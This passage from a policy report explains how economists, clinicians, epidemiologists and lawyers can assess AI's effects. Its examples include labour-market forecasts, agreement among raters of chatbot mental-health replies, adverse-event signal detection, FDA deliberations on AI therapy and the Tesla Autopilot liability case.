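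In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens tested growing demand for AI skills alongside five other possible influences, including a fall in overall demand for labour and a decline in the foreign-born population. They attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to the demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. But demand for skills that young applicants lack is different from employers using AI to do those applicants' work.

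Governments should take the decline seriously because it appears in several independent sets of records, but they can't yet tell how much of it AI caused. The most useful next step would be to repeat the Danish comparison in the United States with recent data. ADP's data can't currently be used for this because the records don't identify the firms. A statistical agency could do it by surveying employers about AI and linking their answers to hiring records.

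### Incentives and externalities

Economists can also spot problems before any indicator changes, by asking who pays for a decision and who benefits. A firm that trains a junior accountant bears the cost, but a rival may hire that accountant later. If AI can do the junior's work, each firm can save money by training nobody, and ten years later all of them may be short of experienced accountants. Economists call this an externality, meaning an effect on outsiders that the decision-maker ignores.

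Suppose that releasing an AI model carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people, and that a $50 million safety test would remove the danger. The test is worth paying for from society's point of view because it prevents an expected loss of $100 million. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the test saves it an expected $10 million, so it has a reason to skip the test. An economist can do this calculation for a regulator, but the 1% estimate has to come from people who know how such a model could cause damage.

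Taxes can also push firms towards automation. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 in pay and $5,000 in payroll tax, while an AI tool does the same job for $52,000. The employer saves $3,000 by replacing the worker, even though the tool costs more than the worker's pay. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Abbott and Bogenschneider's 2018 argument that existing tax systems have this kind of bias, which also shrinks the tax base.

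### A survey of 560 forecasters

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed survey so far of what economists expect from AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team gave more weight to the underrepresented groups. Weighting for age or region can't correct for other differences, such as interest in AI.

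Respondents read three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030, at no more than a human's cost and with no less reliability:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
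- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. Everyone then made unconditional forecasts, which account for everything they think might happen, and conditional forecasts for each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050, first unconditional and then for rapid progress.

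| Group | Annual GDP growth | Labour force participation | Wealth share of richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75.0% |
| Public | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

The economists' median unconditional forecast of growth for 2030 was 2.5%, compared with about 2% in most government and private forecasts. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast was 3.3%. Differences in growth compound, so by 2050 the American economy would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast.

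In early 2025, 62.6% of adults had a job or were looking for one, a share called the labour force participation rate. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and to 55% if it is rapid. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues rounded to 10 million lost jobs. Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the change.

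Economists also thought rapid progress would raise the median household's real income from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 and cut workers' share of economic output from 55% to 45%. They were very unsure about all these forecasts. Their median 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

Few of these forecasts go beyond what the United States has already experienced. Economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the respondents who forecast the fastest growth by 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh such obstacles.

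### What the economists disagree about

Two economists can make the same growth forecast for different reasons. Suppose Ana gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 7% growth, while Ben gives it a 50% chance and thinks it would bring 3%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Ana's forecast is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5%. If rapid progress arrived, Ana would raise her forecast by 4.5 percentage points and Ben would raise his by 0.5.

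Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to separate such disagreements. Imagine picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, then a growth rate from the range the economist considers possible. The variance of the result has four parts. For Ana and Ben, they work out as follows:

1. **Uncertainty within a scenario.** Suppose Ana and Ben each have a standard deviation of one point around their forecast for each scenario. This contributes a variance of 1.
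2. **Disagreement about economic effects.** Ben thinks rapid progress five times as likely as Ana does, so his view gets five-sixths of the weight in that scenario. The average forecast there is 7/6 + 3 × 5/6 = 3.67%, and the variance around it is 2.22. The scenario's average probability is 30%, so it contributes 0.67. Without rapid progress they agree, which adds nothing.
3. **Uncertainty about the pace of AI.** The average forecasts for the two scenarios, 3.67% and 2%, differ by 1.67 points, or 2.78 when squared. Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. The average is 0.17, and 0.17 × 2.78 = 0.47.
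4. **Disagreement about the pace of AI.** The variance of their two probabilities, 10% and 50%, is 0.04, and 0.04 × 2.78 = 0.11.

The total is 2.25. Ana and Ben's disagreement about economic effects (0.67) is six times as large as their disagreement about pace (0.11). The real economists' answers were even more lopsided:

| Share of total variance | Ana and Ben | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
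|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 44% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about economic effects | 30% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the pace of AI | 21% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About four-fifths of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Of the remaining disagreement between economists, 98% (16.1 out of 16.4) is about what AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham's 2025 review of growth forecasts had concluded the opposite, that forecasters disagree mostly about AI rather than about economics.

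The result depends heavily on how much economists think rapid AI progress would affect growth. The published variances imply that, on average, they expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. The variance attributed to disagreement about the pace of progress grows with the square of that effect, so if they had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same spread of probabilities would have contributed about a hundred times as much variance. The decomposition therefore describes these economists' beliefs and would differ for people who expect explosive growth.

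Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts. As a result, some disagreement about the pace of AI progress is counted as disagreement about its economic effects. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the median growth forecasts for 2030 were close, at 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Even if, assuming progress was not rapid, half the economists had been certain it would be slow and the other half certain it would be moderate, a difference of that size would explain only about 3.5% of the total variance.

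### Objections to the survey

Respondents may have imagined the same scenario differently. One economist might picture rapid progress as brilliant software with clumsy robots, while another pictures fully automated factories. Their growth forecasts would then seem to differ because they disagreed about economics, when part of the disagreement was about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but think the effect was small. In their written reasons, the respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

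A more serious worry is that history may be a bad guide. Electricity could not do research, and no earlier technology could replace people at most tasks. Some growth models predict explosive growth if AI can automate both production and research, because each would speed up the other. The questionnaire displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stuck too closely to those data. They reply that the economists gave specific reasons for expecting delays, such as the time it takes to build power plants and reorganise firms. The median AI expert didn't expect growth anywhere near 30% either. These are good reasons to doubt explosive growth by 2030, but much weaker ones for 2050, when firms would have had 20 more years to adapt.

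AI has also advanced quickly since the survey closed. By February 2026, the median economist in a separate expert panel, LEAP, already gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with a median of 10% in this survey. Karger and colleagues note that LEAP's economic forecasts were still similar, with median growth in 2030 of 3.0% under rapid progress. If economists now raised their average probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% but still thought it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall growth forecast for 2030 would rise by only about 0.4 points. Faster progress makes the survey's probabilities out of date, but only evidence about AI's economic effects can show whether its forecasts for each scenario are wrong.

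Economists' forecasts for individual occupations suggest that they are unsure where those effects will appear. Whether they expected an occupation to grow by 2030 was unrelated to a standard rating of its exposure to AI. That rating comes from the same study as the main ratings Brynjolfsson and colleagues used.

### Forecasts and policy preferences

Survey respondents also predicted the effects of six policies and said, separately, whether governments should adopt them. Support for a policy often did not match its predicted effects. Economists thought guaranteeing everyone a federally funded job would raise labour force participation more than any of the other policies, but only 13.7% supported it. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but 62.3% supported it, some because they thought it would make society more stable. The most popular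 policy among economists was retraining for displaced workers, with 71.8% in favour. They expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to growth and one percentage point to participation in 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

The public's economic forecasts were fairly close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a job guarantee. The public also favoured a universal basic income of $1,000 a month by 48% to 30%, while economists were almost evenly split, with 37% for and 38% against. Economists predicted that this income would lower labour force participation by two percentage points. Whether a guaranteed income is worth that reduction depends on how much someone values work, security and equality, which economists can't settle through their expertise.

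Economists' policy preferences reflect their predictions as well as their values. An economist who opposes a job guarantee may expect it to waste money or draw people out of more productive jobs, and neither effect would show up clearly in a forecast of participation. A panel's organisers can check for this by asking for forecasts of those effects too. They should report the forecasts as expert testimony and report votes for or against a policy separately, so that a minister who quotes "72% of economists" knows the figure measures support for retraining rather than the probability that it will work.

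## What clinicians and public health specialists can contribute

Economists can follow hiring through payroll records, but no comparable record shows whether chatbots harm their users' health. Clinicians, such as psychiatrists, psychologists and nurses, can judge whether a particular message suggests psychosis or whether a chatbot's reply to it was safe. Public health specialists can estimate how many people in a population use a product and how many of them fall ill, and investigate whether the product is the cause.

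Clinicians and public health specialists cannot easily do each other's jobs. A psychiatrist who admits ten patients with delusions may notice that six of them use chatbots. But if 60% of people their age use chatbots, six is the expected number even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The psychiatrist also never meets the people who felt better after talking to a chatbot and stayed at home.

### Clinicians as judges of chatbot replies

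At least 170 experts helped OpenAI update ChatGPT in October 2025. They came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety or gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that the updated model gave fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, with a fall of 39% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% in conversations where users seemed emotionally dependent on AI, and 52% for suicide and self-harm.

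OpenAI estimated its headline figure of 65 to 80% from real conversations, using the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians judged conversations that OpenAI had picked for difficulty, so their results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the study itself and did not disclose how it paid the clinicians.

The clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI called fair. That may flatter them, because two people who labelled replies at random would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

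kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychiatrists rate 100 replies. Each calls 80 of them acceptable and 20 unsafe, and they agree on 74:

| | Second: acceptable | Second: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First: acceptable | 67 | 13 |
| First: unsafe | 13 | 7 |

By chance, both would say "acceptable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "unsafe" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. It is so low because, as the table shows, the second psychiatrist flagged only 7 of the 20 replies that the first considered unsafe. If each had called half the replies unsafe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. OpenAI published neither kappa nor the share of replies that each clinician rejected,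 so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Kappa can also look poor when people agree about almost everything. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found this in *DistressBench*, a test by the company Scale AI of chatbots' replies to people in crisis. Three clinicians checked replies against criteria that included whether the chatbot made clear that it could not replace professional care. They agreed on 92.8% of the criteria about such disclaimers, yet kappa was only 0.27. The replies met only about 5% of these criteria, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

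Rein and colleagues therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which assumes little chance agreement when one answer is rare. If *p* is the share of "met" answers, chance agreement under AC1 is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 9.5% here, and the result is 0.92. But their figures imply that when one clinician thought a reply had met a disclaimer criterion, another agreed only about three times in ten. Such disagreement hardly matters for disclaimers, but it would matter a great deal if the rare answer were "this reply could get someone killed". Organisers should publish the whole table of answers, because no single coefficient can show both the high overall agreement and the low agreement on the rare answer.

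### Why some panels of clinicians agree and others don't

Other studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford University, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four AI models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and did not know which model wrote each reply. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder.

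Interviews showed that much of this disagreement came from the psychiatrists applying different standards. On a scale for how well a reply explained the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5, reserving high scores for replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither view. Three people can't represent psychiatry, but if a company hires only three psychiatrists, its standard may depend on which three it hires.

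The psychiatrists also barely distinguished between how severe a harm would be and how likely it was, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. A regulator who needs both for a risk estimate should probably get the likelihood from another source. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only marginally better than chance, even though clinicians normally know far more about a patient than a chat transcript contains.

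Agreement was much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues at the mental health company Spring Health (2026). Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI models playing users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They trained beforehand, answered 30 specific items about each conversation and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.77. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier attempt with 15 clinicians, in which pairs of clinicians gave the same answer only 36 to 48% of the time, depending on the question.

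Training and precise questions probably explain much of the improvement. But the company also changed its scoring guide, and colleagues at one firm may share habits that other clinicians don't. Some serious disagreements remained. The journal version of *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that in 63 of 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

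Rein and colleagues' data provide the clearest evidence that clinicians' agreement depends on what they are asked. When three clinicians judged whether a chatbot's last reply met specific criteria, their agreement (kappa) was 0.64. When they rated the overall safety of each reply in the same conversations, it was about 0.03, and the researchers discarded those ratings. The clinicians agreed well on the specific criterion of whether a reply offered suitable crisis services. They agreed less on whether it had "identified" the user's distress, because nobody had told them whether the chatbot had to name the distress or could just act on it.

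Clinicians can therefore judge fairly reliably whether a reply contains what they think it should. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it still left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians wanted, which is a problem a company can fix.

Clinicians' time is scarce, so companies increasingly use AI judges to apply clinicians' standards to thousands of chatbot replies. Bentley and colleagues' AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (alpha was 0.81). The earlier version of the judge was far too lenient, rating 88% of chatbot behaviour as best practice when the clinicians gave that rating to 46%.

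Agreement with an AI judge can also be high because the questions are easy. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed simulated conversations with teenagers, and the best AI judge matched their majority on 91% of decisions. Most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about how good a reply was, alpha was 0.66.

Small samples add more uncertainty. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), an AI judge missed 2 of 13 problems (15.4%) according to one clinician's labels and 1 of 18 (5.6%) according to another's, so a company could truthfully quote either figure. Agreement also varies between models. When psychiatrists rated four models for *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, their agreement on safety (intraclass correlation) was 0.45 for GPT-4o and between 0.59 and 0.68 for the other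 three. A panel should therefore measure its agreement again whenever it rates a new model.

### Surveillance, from case definition to action

Public health specialists would start with a case definition, which is a rule for deciding what to count. For self-harm linked to chatbots, a case might be an injury that needed medical treatment, in someone who had discussed self-harm with a chatbot during the previous week. Counting every injured person who uses chatbots would catch more true cases but also many unrelated ones. Bentley and colleagues put OpenAI's estimate for suicidal intent at roughly 1.2 million weekly users, but that estimate is based on conversations and contains no information about injuries.

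Next, someone has to report the cases. A hospital that never asks patients about chatbots will report none, while a doctor, a relative and a journalist may all report the same death. The specialists therefore need a standard reporting form and a way to remove duplicates.

They also need a denominator, the number of people exposed. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and one in 1,000 people of similar ages needs treatment for self-harm each year. About 10,000 users will then need treatment every year even if the chatbot has no effect. Newspapers could therefore report many genuine cases without showing that the chatbot causes self-harm.

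Often nobody knows the denominator. Drug regulators have the same problem, because doctors report suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. One of their solutions is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix for others. Suppose a reporting system holds 1,000 reports about chatbot A, of which 30 mention self-harm, and 10,000 reports about other chatbots, of which 50 do:

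(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

If self-harm were as common in chatbot A's reports as in the others', only five would mention it. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three cases, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what would be expected by chance, is at least 4. For chatbot A, that statistic is about 79.

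This is a signal that someone should investigate, but it isn't a rate, because the calculation doesn't include the number of users. Suppose chatbot A has 30 million users and the others have 10 million between them. Chatbot A then has one self-harm report per million users and the others have five per million, even though the ratio is 6. The ratio is high because chatbot A's users rarely complain about anything else. If the company fixed a billing fault and 500 complaints about it disappeared, the ratio would double to 12 with no additional injuries. A surge in billing complaints would lower the ratio and could hide a real problem.

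Nor does the ratio show that chatbot A caused any injuries. It may attract lonelier users than its rivals do, or a lawsuit in the news may have prompted families to report old cases. Investigators would first read the 30 reports and, where families agree, the conversations. They could then compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot. To judge whether a link is causal, epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965:

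| Consideration | Question about chatbot A and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is self-harm among users than among similar non-users? |
| Consistency | Do studies in other places, with other methods, agree? |
| Specificity | Is the link with self-harm in particular, or with ill health of every kind? |
| Temporality | Did people start using the chatbot before they began to harm themselves? |
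| Gradient | Do heavier users face a higher risk? |
| Plausibility | Could the chatbot's replies lead someone to self-harm? |
| Coherence | Does the link fit what else is known, such as national trends? |
| Experiment | Does self-harm fall when the company changes the chatbot? |
| Analogy | Do similar influences, such as some online forums, have similar effects? |

Hill did not require a causal claim to meet a set number of these considerations. Only temporality is strictly necessary, because a cause must come before its effect. It is especially hard to establish here because distress can lead people to use chatbots. For the same reason, finding more distress among heavier users (a gradient) would be weak evidence of causation, since the most distressed people may talk to the chatbot most. Clinicians' ratings of unsafe replies mainly support the plausibility of a causal link.

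Experiments would be far more informative, and AI companies are well placed to run them because they can release an update to some users before others. Suppose a company with 10 million chatbot users gives a safety update to a random half of them four weeks early. At one case per 1,000 people a year, each half should have about 385 cases in those four weeks. A gap of more than about 55 cases, or 14%, would be unlikely to arise by chance. The company would need to link user accounts to hospital records, which raises serious questions of privacy and consent.

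Regulators can add a question to hospital forms or demand the company's records based on a signal of possible harm, even without proof that its chatbot caused the harm. Withdrawing a chatbot that may also keep some people alive requires much stronger evidence.

### What experts told the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about AI therapy on 6 November 2025. The committee considered only products intended to diagnose or treat mental illness, which excludes general-purpose chatbots. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

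The agency described an imaginary chatbot therapist that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. It then asked what would change if people could buy the device without a prescription, or if it diagnosed users by itself, treated several conditions, or was used by children. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that panel members at times seemed not to know what to say.

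The witnesses disagreed about the evidence. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot Jacobson's team had trained on expert-written dialogues, produced strong improvements in depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Part of the disagreement may come from what the trial tested. Staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the results are evidence for a supervised chatbot and much weaker evidence for one that people use alone at home.

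Witnesses also disagreed about where to draw the line between medical devices and "wellness" apps, which escape most FDA oversight. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which sells a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that such products can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Slingshot AI has a commercial interest in the answer, but a regulator could test Zuckerman's claim by following users of wellness apps over time.

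The committee thought the prescription device could widen access to care, but worried about missed warnings of self-harm, bad advice, bias and overuse. Members wanted trials to measure patients' symptoms and daily functioning, and to count the dangerous messages a device fails to catch. They doubted that people on a waiting list make a good comparison group. They considered every non-prescription version significantly riskier, and wanted even stronger evidence for children. Once a device was on sale, they wanted the FDA to make sure that someone tracked changes in its performance and patterns of heavy use, and that patients and clinicians had a clear way to report harm.

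This advice would be more useful with numbers. For example, the minutes give no acceptable rate of missed crises, so two companies could both claim to follow the committee's advice even if one missed ten times as many crises as the other.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on all medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA stresses on the paper's page that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Many companies had expected draft guidance next, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. Covington notes that the FDA took a similar route with earlier kinds of AI, publishing a discussion paper in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

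Some of the ideas in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) resemble the committee's advice. Members had wanted a common scale for how independently a device acts, like the one for self-driving cars. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests testing devices regularly after release and having clinicians review samples of their output.

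According to the paper, the FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen had warned the committee against this approach, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Lenz thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. If so, the FDA should get those powers before it relaxes its approval requirements.

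*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency received hundreds of comments. By late September, the agency still had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from a company that makes a mental health app. The committee's advice on monitoring therefore applied to products that were not yet on sale, while millions of people were confiding in general-purpose chatbots that the advice did not cover.

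### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug safety methods assume that the product stays the same. A pill sold in March has the same ingredients in November, but OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and has since released many others. If 25 of the 30 reports about chatbot A came from before an update, the signal may concern a model that nobody uses any more. Reports therefore need to record the date and, if possible, the model. Even device manufacturers may not know when their own products have changed, because many build on another company's model. Covington notes that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect such updates.

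Exposure is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug, which doctors measure in milligrams. A chatbot's "dose" could be minutes, messages or particular replies. Exposure can also depend on how people reach the chatbot. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* tested chatbots with the same kinds of questions about suicide through the interface that software developers use and through the apps that the public uses. Chatbots answered the most dangerous questions directly 24.8% of the time through the developer interface and 4.6% of the time through the apps. A survey that recorded only which company's chatbot people used would miss this difference.

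The third difference is who holds the data. American law requires drug companies to report serious side effects to the FDA, but a company whose chatbot is not a medical device has no such duty to the agency. AI companies hold the conversations and hospitals hold the records of injuries, so neither can see whether the two are connected. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged the FDA to make companies open their models to independent testing. Such testing would help clinicians judge the models' replies, but epidemiologists would still lack data on what happened to users.

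In principle, chatbots could be easier to study than drugs. A drug company rarely knows whether a patient took the pill, while an AI company can have a record of every message and which model answered it. An independent body could link these records to hospital data for users who consent, and publish only totals. Those users may not be representative, since some of the most distressed may refuse, but the body could at least compare injuries before and after each model update.

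## What lawyers contribute, and how courts and legislatures test experts

Suppose a body linked chat records to hospital data and found that 3 in 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot needed treatment for self-harm each year, compared with 2 in 1,000 similar people who didn't use it. An epidemiologist can say whether to believe the comparison, and a lawyer can explain its legal consequences, including whether an injured user could win damages, whether a regulator could demand the company's records, and whether a court would uphold an order to change the chatbot.

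### Legal judgments and probability forecasts

The injured user would probably lose. In an American civil case, the claimant must usually show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If users' risk is *R* times that of similar non-users, and the product causes the whole difference, then it causes (*R* − 1) / *R* of the users' injuries. Here *R* is 1.5, so the share is one-third. Unless something else sets this user apart, the probability that the chatbot caused this injury is therefore about 33%, below the 50% threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and required evidence that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

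But if the chatbot had a million heavy users, it would cause 1,000 injuries a year, and perhaps none of the victims could win a lawsuit. A regulator would be badly wrong to take the failed lawsuits as evidence of safety.

A legal judgment applies a rule to facts and usually ends in a yes or a no. A civil court gives the same verdict on a claim that is 51% likely to be true as on one that is 99% likely. Criminal courts require far more certainty, while regulators may often act on much less. When other experts supply a probability, a lawyer can tell the panel which legal threshold that probability has to meet.

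Lawyers make forecasts as well as legal judgments. "The agency has no power to demand training data" is a legal judgment, while "there is a 70% chance that a court would agree" is a forecast that organisers can later check. A panel should ask for both, since a lawyer may be sure that a rule is lawful and still expect the current judges to strike it down.

Regulators' powers to demand evidence vary a lot. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from providers of general-purpose AI and evaluate their models. The FDA can't do the same with a chatbot that isn't a medical device. American courts can set aside a federal agency's rule if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to explain its reasoning, and they normally look only at the evidence the agency had when it decided. A lawyer should therefore read the questions put to an expert panel before the experts answer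 them. If the rule is meant to protect children and the panel was asked only about adults, the agency can't easily fill that gap once someone sues.

### A fatal crash, element by element

To win a negligence claim, a claimant generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 shows how much that proof depends on other fields. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour and overriding Autopilot's limit of 45, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet but did not sound an alarm or brake. The crash killed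 Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

**Duty.** Whether Tesla owed a duty to people standing beside the road is a question of law, but the answer can depend on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash, federal investigators recommended that carmakers restrict such features to the conditions they were designed for. A psychologist who studies automation can explain why drivers stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. Duty is much less settled for chatbots. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

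**Breach.** The victims' side sued for defective design and failure to warn, so they had to prove a defect, not carelessness. In Florida, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An engineer can say whether Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on rural roads like this one, where the owner's manual told drivers not to use part of it. Survey researchers can measure what consumers expect. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The victims' side treated this as evidence of confusion, but Tesla could cite the other 93%. A lawyer has to say whether a confused minority is enough to prove a defect.

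McGee admitted to looking down, and Tesla argued that this was the only cause of the crash. Crash reconstruction specialists can work out which safety features were active, but whether McGee would have watched the road without Autopilot is a question about human behaviour. The victims' own safety expert, Missy Cummings, conceded that any answer would be speculative. Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries (Stempel, 2025).

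**Damage.** Doctors can describe the injuries and economists can estimate lost earnings, but no field has a scientific way to put a dollar value on parents' loss of a daughter. In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Carscoops. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums are Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the losses at about $129 million.

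The 33% is the share of blame jurors assigned to Tesla, not their estimate of the probability that Autopilot contributed to the crash. They could hold Tesla liable only if they thought it more likely than not that Autopilot contributed, so using 33% as that probability in a risk model would be a mistake. A panel that assesses a legal claim element by element should also ask its lawyers about the claim as a whole, because majority votes on linked legal findings can contradict each other.

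Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed, and in July business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

A judge in an American federal court can stop a jury from hearing an unreliable expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a witness must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls the witness must also show that it is more likely than not that:

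1. the witness's specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
2. the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

To judge whether expert testimony is reliable, courts often use four factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists generally accept it. Judges can skip factors that don't suit the subject. In 1999 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges must also screen testimony from engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

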